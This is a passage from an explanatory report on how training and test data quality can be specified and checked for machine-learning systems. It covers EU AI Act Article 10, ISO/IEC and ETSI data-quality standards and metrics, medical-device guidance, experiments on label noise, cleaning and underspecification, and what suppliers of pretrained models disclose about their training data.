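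Parliament's version would have required teams to check their data, so a team that ran a sensible check and missed 3% of the wrong labels could have complied. The final version sets a requirement for the result: the data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". This makes it harder to know when a team has done enough, because it can nearly always pay another person to review every label. Cost and time presumably count in deciding what is possible, but Article 10 gives no way to weigh them. The summary on the Commission's page omits both qualifiers and describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors", though the page carries a warning that its summaries are not legally binding.

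"Complete" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the records have no missing values or that they cover every condition in which the system will be used. The landing detector's dataset could have a height in every reading but lack landings on wet gravel in strong wind, which would make it complete only in the first sense.

Datasets may have the required characteristics individually or in combination. This could help a developer like the SMIRK team, whose development data had no children but whose full dataset included every type of pedestrian. But if a provider may combine training data with test data, the training data could omit a group entirely without breaking this rule. AMLAS is stricter because it applies the requirements to each dataset.

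Article 10 also lists practices that providers must follow, including recording where data came from, managing labelling and cleaning, assessing how much data they need, and identifying gaps. One of the most useful is stating assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Under this rule, the developers of the American health-care algorithm would have had to write down their assumption that medical spending reflected medical need, and a reviewer could have objected. Article 10 sets no minimum dataset size or maximum error rate, and it does not expressly require test data to be independent of training data.

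### Bias and sensitive data

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This requirement is narrower than the engineering criterion that data contain no bias. Too many photographs taken on sunny days would be a bias in the engineering sense, but Article 10 covers it only if it is likely to have one of those effects.

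Article 10 places particular emphasis on feedback, where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects most applicants from one district. The bank then gets few repayment records from there, so the next model has little data to correct the mistake.

Testing whether a model treats ethnic groups differently usually requires data on people's ethnicity, which EU law protects as a special category of personal data. Article 10 used to include an exception for such testing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to organisations that use high-risk systems. It applies only when the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The holder must also restrict access to the data and delete it once the bias has been corrected or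 the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The deletion rule protects people's privacy, but it may make later checks harder. If a provider retrains its model a year after correcting a bias, it may need the same information again to check whether the bias has returned.

### When the duties apply

The amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to two later dates:

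- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices

The regulation gives late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as the reasons. It also clarifies a grace period for providers that have lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date. They can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A system trained on poor data in 2027 could therefore stay on sale. The recital explaining this does not settle whether retraining on better data counts as a significant change. If retraining does count, some providers would have a reason not to fix known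 faults in their data.

### How standards are meant to fill in the words

If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the duties the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The provider remains responsible for meeting the Act, but it no longer has to work out alone what "sufficiently representative" means.

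The main international candidate is ISO/IEC 5259, a six-part series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 1 covers terminology, Part 5 governance and Part 6 visualisation. The other three bear most directly on a dataset:

- Part 2 has a model of data quality, measures for it and guidance on reporting the results, according to BSI's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning*. Natale (2024) lists characteristics it defines for machine learning, including representativeness, balance, diversity, relevance and auditability.
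- Part 3 has requirements for managing data quality. Its scope, given in CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024), excludes detailed processes, methods and metrics, so a team has to find its pass marks elsewhere.
- Part 4 describes common ways of organising the work. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) shows that these include approaches to labelling data for supervised learning.

In November 2024, drafts of Parts 3 and 4 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were at the enquiry stage, when national members comment. The two bodies had reportedly adopted Part 4 by November 2026. Adoption alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity, which also depends on a listing in the Official Journal.

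Following the international series, ISO/IEC 5259, would not be enough to show compliance with Article 10. Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis compared the two texts statement by statement in *Mapping Data Governance Requirements* and found some similar ideas but no requirements that aligned directly. They identified 22 requirements in Article 10 and at least 135 in ISO/IEC 5259. Article 10's requirements used 74 terms that the Act does not define, 44 of them for activities. None of the 22 concepts defined in Part 1 of the series matched a definition in the Act.

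The result partly reflects a demanding test, which counted only a full match as direct alignment. A standard is supposed to be more detailed than a law, and six or so technical requirements could together satisfy one legal requirement. But the difference in wording is a real obstacle. Article 10 uses "shall" because it imposes duties, whereas standards often use "should" or "may", so a company could follow a standard correctly and still breach the Act by skipping an optional step.

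Europe is therefore writing its own standards. The draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284, is meant to define metrics and methods for assessing their representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. Another draft, prEN 18283, covers bias. Both were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), but a related standard on quality management, EN 18286, had been published.

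James Davenport, who convenes the working group, set out the plans for the dataset standard in a talk, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). The standard was to cover poisoned data, labelling, maintenance and retirement, as well as the independence of test data, which Article 10 does not mention. The section on measuring bias carried the note "help welcomed". The group was not trying to standardise the exception for sensitive data, because it is a permission rather than a requirement and the committee lacked the knowledge to turn phrases such as "strictly necessary" into criteria an engineer could check.

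### ETSI's 18 metrics

ETSI, another European standards body, has published formulas that teams can use now. Its *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (TR 104 180, 2026) defines 18 metrics and tests them on two public datasets. As a technical report, it is not binding, and ETSI recommends developing it into a formal specification. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) sorts the metrics into four groups.

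| Group | Question | Examples of ETSI's results |
|---|---|---|
| Basic quality | Are the data complete, accurate, consistent and free of duplicates? | Engine data 100% complete, census data 99.1% |
| Usability | Are the data available, traceable and up to date? | Engine data 75% traceable, because some units were unclear |
| Fairness | Do the data treat groups evenly? | Women's rate of high earnings 0.36 times men's |
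| Privacy | Can anyone identify people or read sensitive details? | Some people in the census data identifiable from age, race, sex and country |

The formulas are simple. Three of them are:

completeness = values present / values expected

mean bias = average of (observed value − true value)

disparate impact ratio = rate of favourable outcomes in the protected group / rate in the reference group

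Applied to the landing detector, these measures show how averages can hide problems in the data (the figures here are invented). If 2% of heights are missing and the other four fields are full, completeness is 99.6%, even if every missing height comes from a wet landing. If the altimeter reads 3 feet high over wet ground and 3 feet low over dry ground, with equal numbers of readings from each, the mean bias is zero. ETSI's coverage metric would also give 100% for surfaces because all four appear in the recordings, even though only 12 of the 48 combinations of conditions appear.

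The first test dataset had 20,631 rows of readings from a NASA simulation of 100 aircraft engines wearing out. ETSI gave it 100% for accuracy after examining 192 temperature readings from one engine. It calculated their average and standard deviation, then counted a reading as accurate if it was within three standard deviations of the average.

This test is a very weak check of accuracy. If the sensor had read 20 degrees too high throughout, the average and both limits would have risen by 20 degrees, and the score would still have been 100%. In any set of numbers, at most one in nine can lie more than three standard deviations from the set's average, so the score could not have fallen below about 89%.

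An independent range would be a better check. ETSI cites one, 640 to 645 degrees, but gives the unit as Celsius in one place and Rankine, a scale that starts at absolute zero, in another. Because 642 degrees Rankine is about 84 degrees Celsius, a team that took the wrong unit from ETSI's report could reject every correct reading.

ETSI's measure of reliability has a different weakness. It divides the standard deviation by the average, so steadier readings score better, and an altimeter stuck at 100 feet would score perfectly. ETSI recognises this and suggests also requiring a minimum amount of variation.

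### Is the income gap a fault in the data?

The second dataset, UCI Adult, has 32,561 training records from the 1994 US census database. Developers use it to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In these records, 6,662 of 21,790 men (30.6%) and 1,179 of 10,771 women (10.9%) are labelled as high earners. The disparate impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is about 0.36, far below the 0.8 that ETSI gives as a common warning level. ETSI classifies this as "representation bias".

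The gap could have several causes, each of which would produce the same ratio. It could reflect real incomes, since American women earned less than men on average in 1994 and even a perfectly accurate survey would have shown a difference. It could come from the sample, if the women in it were unusually low earners. Or it could come from the labels, if the records understated women's incomes more than men's.

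ETSI acknowledges that checking the incomes would need a source such as tax records. Its label test covered only the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000, less than 0.5% of the records. The dataset correctly marks all of them as high earners.

The ratio also doesn't measure representation in the usual sense. Women make up only 33% of the dataset, although they were nearly half of American workers at the time. Deleting nine-tenths of the women at random would reduce their share to about 5%, but the ratio would stay close to 0.36.

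The disparate impact ratio is better suited to decisions than to records of fact. In ETSI's worked example, a tool selects 80% of one group of job applicants for interview and 56% of another, a ratio of 0.70. Someone can examine why the tool selected applicants at those rates and change it if the reasons are poor. The census label records what people earned, so changing it to improve the ratio would make it false. To raise the census ratio to 0.8, a developer would have to relabel 1,456 women as high earners. If the original labels were right, this would make 4.5% of all the labels wrong, yet ETSI's label test would still give 100%.

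Whether the gap is a problem depends on how the data is used. An economist studying incomes in 1994 needs the gap in the data. But a company that trained a model on the same records to suggest salaries could offer women less because earlier employers had paid them less, even if every record were accurate. Article 10's duty to examine data for bias points to the second use, because the duty concerns likely harm.

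A metric can show how large a difference is, whether it has changed since the last version and whether it exceeds a limit, but people have to determine the cause and set the limit. Markovic reports that ETSI's working group has built an open-source tool that scores any dataset on all 18 metrics. The tool can help a team find differences to investigate, but treating its scores as final would contradict ETSI's own conclusion that assessment is not "a mechanical process".

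The metrics can also conflict. Removing sex, race and age from the census data would make people harder to identify and improve the privacy score, but nobody could then calculate the ratio for men and women.

### What medical regulators ask

In Europe, many medical devices that use AI will have to meet Article 10 as well as medical-device law. The amending regulation lets the Commission limit duties that duplicate those in equally protective product laws, and gives it until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

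Regulators from several countries have also agreed on general principles. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), published ten of them in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). They build on a 2021 list from the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator. Four bear directly on data:

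- The datasets used in clinical evaluation represent the intended patients.
- Training data are independent of test data.
- The reference standard, meaning the method that supplies the right answers, is fit for purpose.
- The choice and design of the model suit the available data.

The second principle fills the gap in Article 10. In medicine, training and test data may not be independent if they come from the same patient or hospital. The third principle matters because doctors often disagree. One radiologist's label is weaker evidence of cancer than a biopsy, so a developer has to explain why the chosen labelling method is good enough.

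The FDA gave more detail in draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The agency asks manufacturers to describe how they collected, processed and labelled their data, how they kept development and test data separate, and how well the data represent the people the device is for. Like the principles, the guidance is not legally binding, but it matters in practice because manufacturers have to persuade the FDA during review that the device is safe and effective.

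STANDING Together, an international research project, goes further on diversity. Its recommendations appeared in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), after a consensus process with more than 350 participants from 58 countries. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who document datasets, who should explain who is in the data, who is missing and how people are assigned to groups in the records. The other 11 are for people who use datasets, who should identify groups at risk of harm and compare the system's performance across them.

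These recommendations are voluntary, and they accept that datasets have limitations. This is realistic, because a hospital can't record patients it never treated, but it leaves the developer to decide what to do about a gap. Suppose a skin-cancer dataset has 1,000 test photographs, of which 20 show dark skin, and the model classifies 18 of those 20 correctly. The model's measured accuracy for dark skin is 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. Good documentation would reveal the small sample, but the developer would still have to collect more photographs or limit its claims for the device.

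## Does data that meets the criteria produce a model that meets its requirements?

AMLAS claims only that suitable data make a safe model possible, though developers who spend months checking their data presumably hope for more. Researchers have tested how data quality affects model behavior by damaging datasets in controlled ways and measuring how much worse the trained models become. They have also trained the same model several times on the same data to see whether it always behaves the same way.

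### Damaging the data on purpose

*The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the broadest experiments on deliberately damaged data. The researchers tested 15 standard algorithms on nine tabular datasets, covering subjects such as credit, house prices and forest cover. They introduced six kinds of fault into the training data, the test data or both, mostly in steps of 10%. A later journal version is titled *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025).

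Most classifiers lost no more than 10% of their F1 score when up to 20% of training labels were wrong, and they lost little when under 40% of training values were missing. Missing values did more harm when they appeared only after training. When enough values were missing, models trained on complete records did worse than a rule that always picks the most common class. Training on incomplete records reduced the harm, which supports Banks and Ashmore's case for including faulty inputs (D5).

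The small neural network was among the more fragile models. On a dataset of 1,000 loans, slight noise in the inputs cut its F1 score by more than 10%. The landing detector is also a small network, with 1,200 recorded landings, and may be closer to this case than to the sturdier models. A 10% loss might be acceptable to a telephone company predicting which customers will leave, but the landing detector is allowed to misclassify at most 1 in 100,000 airborne readings.

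Models can withstand many wrong labels when the errors are random. If 20% of labels flip at random between two classes, about 80% of the labels on any kind of example are still right, so the best prediction doesn't change. But suppose the braking rule mislabels nearly every reading from an aircraft rolling on snow, and these readings make up 2% of the dataset. (The landing-detector figures in this section are invented.) Only about 2% of all labels are wrong, but a network that learns the labels well will be wrong about almost every aircraft rolling on snow.

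*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites a result in which 20% class-dependent label noise reduced test accuracy by up to about 20%. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025), biased selection and wrong labels did more harm than the same amount of missing data, and even small amounts of systematic error affected automatic cleaning tools. A limit on label errors should therefore apply to each surface and wind condition as well as to the whole dataset.

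Some experiments suggest that damaging the training data can improve a model. In *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, Maurino (2025) corrupted 30% and then 50% of the training data. Wrong labels hurt every model, and the best one's F1 score fell from 0.83 to 0.62 at 30% and 0.24 at 50%. But duplicating rows raised the same model's score from 0.83 to 0.96. Maurino suggests that the duplicates improved generalisation. Copies add no information about borrowers, though, so such a large increase makes it more likely that something else differed between the runs.

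Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, followed this with a test of about 51,200 models, using 14 algorithms and up to 80% corruption. Only 6% of the combinations of error, column and algorithm on one dataset, and 8% on another, made a noticeable difference, and in most of those the score rose. Stochastic gradient descent alone accounted for 81 of the 121 cases. In one of them, outliers in a minor column raised its F1 score by an average of 87%, so it was probably already performing badly. Maurino used default settings throughout and acknowledges that they may explain part of some models' sensitivity, so these gains are a poor reason to leave errors in a dataset.

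### Does cleaning help?

*CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) applied automatic cleaning methods to 14 real datasets, most with naturally occurring errors, and compared the results for seven kinds of model over 20 random splits of the data. The table shows these results beside the effects that Budach and colleagues found for similar faults in classification.

| Fault | Effect of the fault (Budach and colleagues) | Cleaning helped (Li and colleagues) | No clear effect | Cleaning did harm |
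|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | High | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong or extreme input values | High | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Wrong training labels | High | 19% | 59% | 22% |
| Uneven classes | Moderate | – | – | – |
| Several spellings of one value | Low | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | Low | 11% | 67% | 22% |

Li and colleagues compared filling in missing values to deleting the records that lacked them. Their figures for input values, spellings and duplicates include some experiments in which they cleaned the test data.

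Li and colleagues cleaned training labels using confident learning, the method described earlier for finding suspect labels. Cleaning made results worse slightly more often than it improved them. The researchers had planted most of the wrong labels themselves. On the only dataset with naturally wrong labels, cleaning made the result worse in 9 of 14 comparisons. Correcting the test labels raised the measured score in 75% of cases, but this only made the measurement more accurate and did not change the model.

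Cleaning often did harm because the tools removed or altered good data. For example, the duplicate detectors deleted records that were not duplicates. Trying several models and cleaning methods and keeping the best combination eliminated the harm for outliers, but not for duplicates.

Reliable repairs can undo most of the harm done by wrong training values. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) concerns numbers that software extracts from scientific papers. With 15% of the training values wrong, the model's average error rose by 32%. Cleaning, which included repairing values that were wrong by a power of ten, brought the average error back to within about 3% of its level with error-free data. When the data had no errors, the same cleaning still flagged 4.5% of the records, and removing them made the model about 5% worse.

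*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes a less successful attempt, which used three methods to detect wrong labels among 870,514 apps. Removing the 7,598 apps that all three methods flagged made almost no difference. Removing the larger groups that the methods flagged between them lowered the AUC by 0.0228, from about 0.79. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random app that Google removed above a random one that Google kept.) The study attributes this drop to the loss of difficult cases, from which the model learned to separate the two kinds of app. But the test labels came from the same source as the training labels and had the same kinds of error, so correct predictions could have lowered a better model's AUC.

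### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a dataset with no errors may not determine what a network learns. Suppose every Airborne reading in the landing data has a height above 2 feet and an airspeed above 45 knots, and every Landed reading is below both. Three rules then fit the recordings perfectly, but they give different answers in two new situations:

| Reading | Correct answer | Landed if below 2 feet | Landed if below 45 knots | Landed if below both |
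|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded approach: 300 feet, 60 knots | Airborne | Airborne | Airborne | Airborne |
| Recorded roll on the strip: 0 feet, 30 knots | Landed | Landed | Landed | Landed |
| New slow approach: 200 feet, 40 knots | Airborne | Airborne | Landed (wrong) | Airborne |
| New low pass: 1 foot, 60 knots | Airborne | Landed (wrong) | Airborne | Airborne |

The slow approach could be routine for the unmanned aircraft if it flies more slowly than the light aircraft that supplied the recordings. All three rules would score perfectly on recordings held back from training. The rule the network learns may depend on its structure or on the random seed, a number that sets things like the network's starting parameters and the order of the examples.

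D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification, meaning that the same training process can produce many models that score equally well on held-back data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish it from bias in the data, which would push every training run towards the same fault, whereas with underspecification one run may produce a good model and the next a bad one.

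They illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

The rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Even perfect records of the early infections could not distinguish the two cases, but by the model's equations about 23% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second.

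D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Accuracy varied much less on some other tests, such as images with altered brightness. Ten models for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, although the unfamiliar-camera test used only 287 images.

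Later work has reproduced the two-rules problem almost exactly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. Each of the million training strings either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, or did neither, so either rule would classify them all correctly. The two rules give different results for the string ")(", which has one bracket of each kind but does not nest them properly.

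All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string. On strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few judged by the first bracket alone. Ordinary testing could not have revealed this shortcut, because the models did not use it on familiar strings. More examples of the familiar kinds would not have distinguished the two main rules, because both give the same answer on all of them.

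More varied data can help a model meet its requirements, but models trained on the same data can still perform differently. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different seeds. Error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on familiar speech but by 8.57 points on another collection, where the run that had done best on familiar speech did worst. In a further test, error rates for Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, differed by 4.68 points between runs. A subgroup check on one model may therefore not hold for another trained on the same data.

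Ginjala and colleagues found that runs differed more in how unequally they treated groups when the training data grew from 100 to 460 hours of similar, clean speech. Increasing the data to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, reduced these differences but did not eliminate them. The researchers could not show statistically whether the amount or the variety mattered more. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) also links differences between runs to the make-up of the training data and to a bias towards simpler rules.

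Counting examples in boxes of height and airspeed would reveal that the landing team's data lacks slow approaches and low passes. The team could resolve the three-rules example by recording both. This is a strong argument for coverage checks when a model has few inputs, but nobody could inspect every empty region in the space of possible camera images.

### When the criteria conflict

Improving a dataset by one criterion can make it worse by another. For example, balancing the classes distorts their natural frequencies. Budach and colleagues found that training data did not need to match the real balance of classes as long as it was at least as even as the real one. But they used an F1 score that weights all classes equally, so their result does not show that balanced data would satisfy a strict limit on false reports of Landed.

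If developers know both sets of proportions, they can correct the network's answers:

corrected odds = network's odds × (odds in service / odds in training)

In the earlier example of balanced data, a well-trained network would give odds of 10 to 1 for Landed on the ambiguous pattern. In service, 5% of readings are Landed, so the corrected odds are 10 × (5/95), or about 0.53, which is a 34% probability of Landed. Airborne is therefore the better answer, as it was with representative data. The correction assumes that the network's probabilities are reliable and that readings within each class look the same in service as in training.

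Adding rare faults creates a similar conflict. Suppose 2% of real landings are so smooth that height falls to zero without a jolt, and in 0.1% of all landings an altimeter sticks at zero while the aircraft is still in flight. Readings from the two can look alike, and in service the smooth landing is 20 times as common. If the team injects the stuck altimeter into 10% of the training landings, the fault becomes about five times as common as the smooth landing. The network may then learn to output In_Air for both, which prevents some false reports of Landed but delays braking after smooth landings. The team may want that trade-off, but it should choose it deliberately.

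Removing contradictions can also remove hard cases, such as the smooth landings on wet ground and probably many of the Google Play apps. A rule could prevent this, for example by requiring a reviewer to approve any deletion of more than 5% of the examples in one condition.

Many of these conflicts ease if each dataset has its own requirements. The training set can have whatever mix produces the best network. One test set can follow natural frequencies while another concentrates on faults and rare conditions. Ashmore and colleagues note that verification data may include deliberately chosen examples that would be inappropriate for training.

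### Check the data or test the model?

One possible conclusion is that effort should go mainly into testing the trained model, because a network can pass its tests even when many training labels are wrong, and perfect labels don't ensure that it will work in new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues call for explicit tests of any required behaviour that testing on ordinary held-back data cannot guarantee.

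Data checks remain a necessary part of a wider assurance case. Ashmore and colleagues argue that any assurance argument must explicitly consider data, but they also treat model verification as a separate and essential stage. If the model fails verification, the developers go back to the data or to training.

The second conclusion is more convincing, mainly because a test's reliability depends on its data. Budach and colleagues found that 20% more wrong labels in the test data could make a classifier's score up to about 10% too low. Errors that training and test data share are worse, because they can make a bad model look good. The American health-care algorithm predicted spending accurately, so it would have passed a test against spending. The landing team would also need thousands of failure-free landings to support even a modest claim, and a hidden backdoor might never activate during them.

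But the evidence does not show that a model trained on checked data will meet its requirements. The landing team should apply the criteria most strictly to the test data. In the training data, it should concentrate on missing conditions and systematic label errors, since stray duplicates matter much less. It should then test the exact network that will fly, and repeat the tests after any retraining, even on identical data.

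The team could also train ten networks with different seeds, which would take little extra work. Where the networks disagree, the data may not have determined how the model should behave, and the team can find these inputs without labelling anything. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of images of objects in unusual settings, although some of that increase reflects harder images. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all ten networks could have learned the same wrong rule. Examining the networks' internal activity may help detect this. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could usually use a bracket model's internal activity on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow, but they have shown this only for small models and simple tasks.

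Judging whether an improvement to the data worked also requires several training runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations based on medical imaging to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another. If the landing team trained one network before cleaning the labels and one after, a difference between them could be due to the seed alone. If it trained ten of each and chose the best one to fly, it would need fresh test landings to measure that network's error rate, because the network may have scored best on the old ones partly by luck.

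## Can the criteria be applied to pretrained models whose data cannot be inspected?

The landing detector reads only four numbers, so its developers can train it from scratch on data they collected. Many teams instead start from a pretrained model, which another company has already trained on a much larger dataset, often without letting customers see the data. They then adapt it in one of three ways:

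- They fine-tune it on a small dataset of their own.
- They give it reference documents to consult.
- They write instructions and leave the model unchanged.

Suppose the unmanned aircraft's developers add a camera to detect the runway ahead. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) describes a shortage of real runway images and notes that one common type of detector generally starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) fine-tunes two downloaded, pretrained YOLO object detectors on a dataset of runway images. Both scored almost perfectly on the dataset's validation images.

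EASA explains that this works because the early layers of a vision network learn to detect edges and colours, which are useful for many tasks. So developers generally freeze those layers and train the later ones on the new task. The first layers to process each image of the strip may therefore have learned nothing from the developers' own data.

### What the developers can still check

Anyone can inspect ImageNet. The table assumes a harder case, in which the supplier keeps the pretraining data private.

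| Criterion | Check on the developers' own images | Check on the pretrained part |
|---|---|---|
| Intent of the requirements (D1) | Trace images to the camera's requirements | Test whether the outputs meet the requirements |
| Bias (D2) | Compare conditions with those at the planned strips | Compare error rates across surfaces, weather and light |
| Sufficiency (D3) | Count combinations of conditions | Test the rare combinations |
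| Correctness (D4) | Review the marked outlines of strips | None on the labels themselves, only on the model's errors |
| Robustness (D5) | Include glare and dirty lenses | Test with the same faults |
| Self-consistency (D6) | Have two people mark the same strips | None on the labels themselves |
| Standards (D7) | Apply the project's labelling rules | Read the supplier's documents |
| Target computer (D8) | Prepare images as the aircraft will | Run the exact model on the aircraft's computer |
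| Verifiability (D9) | Write requirements with a clear pass or fail | Write them for behaviour, because nobody outside can check the data |
| Source and handling | Keep lineage records and hashes | Record the model's version and hash, and rely on the supplier for its earlier history |

Some criteria would be unsuitable for the pretraining data even if developers could inspect it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) removed runway images that fell outside the operational domain before training. Applying the same rule to ImageNet would discard almost all of its images, which show things like leopards and sewing machines, and lose the benefit of pretraining. Relevance and balance therefore make more sense as requirements on the fine-tuning images.

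Errors and biases in the pretraining data can still affect the network's performance. If nearly all the aerial photographs in that data were taken in summer, the network might rely on the contrast with green grass to find strips, and so miss them in snow. Fine-tuning on snowy strips might correct this, but only a test in snow would show whether it worked.

Keeping test data independent is also harder. The runway researchers split their images by runway, but this doesn't control which images the pretrained model has already processed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) warns that foundation models (large models meant for many uses) may have been trained on cases that testers assume are unfamiliar. The camera team should therefore test on photographs taken after the supplier stopped collecting data. Older pictures of the same runway may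 still be in the pretraining set, so remote or newly built runways would make a better test.

The criteria also apply to any reference documents the developers use. For example, a model that answers pilots' questions from a set of airfield charts could direct an aircraft to a closed strip if one chart were out of date, or give inconsistent answers if two charts conflicted.

### What model suppliers have to disclose

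The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including models released under open-source licences. The duty, in Article 53, concerns disclosure, whereas Article 10 sets quality requirements for the data behind high-risk systems. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training and asks for:

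- the amount of each type of data, in one of three ranges
- the names of large public datasets
- the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content (the top 10%, or fewer for small companies)
- general descriptions of private, user and synthetic data
- measures to respect copyright and remove illegal content

The ranges are very broad. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a factor of 10,000. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the supplier used. A supplier that used 2 billion public images would not have to name a dataset of 60 million, and ImageNet is far smaller than that.

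The Commission says the summaries may help developers who build on a model to assess the diversity of its data. But their main purpose is to help people enforce copyright, privacy and other rights. The template does not include label error rates, coverage of conditions or the exact mix of sources, so even a complete and accurate summary would not show whether the data met most of the nine criteria.

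### What the published summaries contain

The duty began to apply in August 2025, but large suppliers were slow to respond. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions for their new models that year. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored each on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness.

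Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty with fines. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Small, open projects earned most of the top grades. Summaries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly received a C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness.

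OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical example. It places the model in the highest range for all four types of data, with more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, which is an archive of web pages. It gives categories such as "legal and government resources" instead of the list of domains called for in the template. It describes the images as natural scenes, objects, people and diagrams. The camera team could not tell from this how many images of landing strips the model had been trained on.

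OpenAI collected the data no later than 6 August 2026, so a photograph taken that October could not be in it. The team would also need to protect its test images afterwards, because OpenAI may train on what individuals enter into ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their settings.

Common Crawl is public, but outsiders can't check what a supplier used if it names only the archive. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) notes that the archive has dated versions and that most suppliers don't say which one they used. The grades measure how well a document informs the public, so a supplier could earn an A+ by clearly describing a badly labelled dataset.

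Disclosure may improve, because the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). California also has a disclosure law, but *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general.

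### What open datasets make possible

Outsiders who have the dataset can search it for mistakes, count examples and look for copies of their test images. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, cites studies that found abusive and even illegal material in common pretraining datasets. It also reports that harmful material in pretraining sometimes makes the system less safe and sometimes safer, so finding a fault in the data is not enough to determine how the model will behave.

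Researchers are developing methods that trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests these methods could help developers choose safer data. If the camera mistook rivers for landing strips, such a method might lead the team to a group of mislabelled aerial photographs. Tracing requires access to the training examples, so only the supplier could do it for a closed model.

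Even open datasets are hard to review at this scale. A person who spent one second on each of a billion images would need almost 32 years without a break.

### Writing the requirement as a test

If developers can't set requirements for the training data, they can set them for the model's results on a chosen set of examples. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines such a specification as

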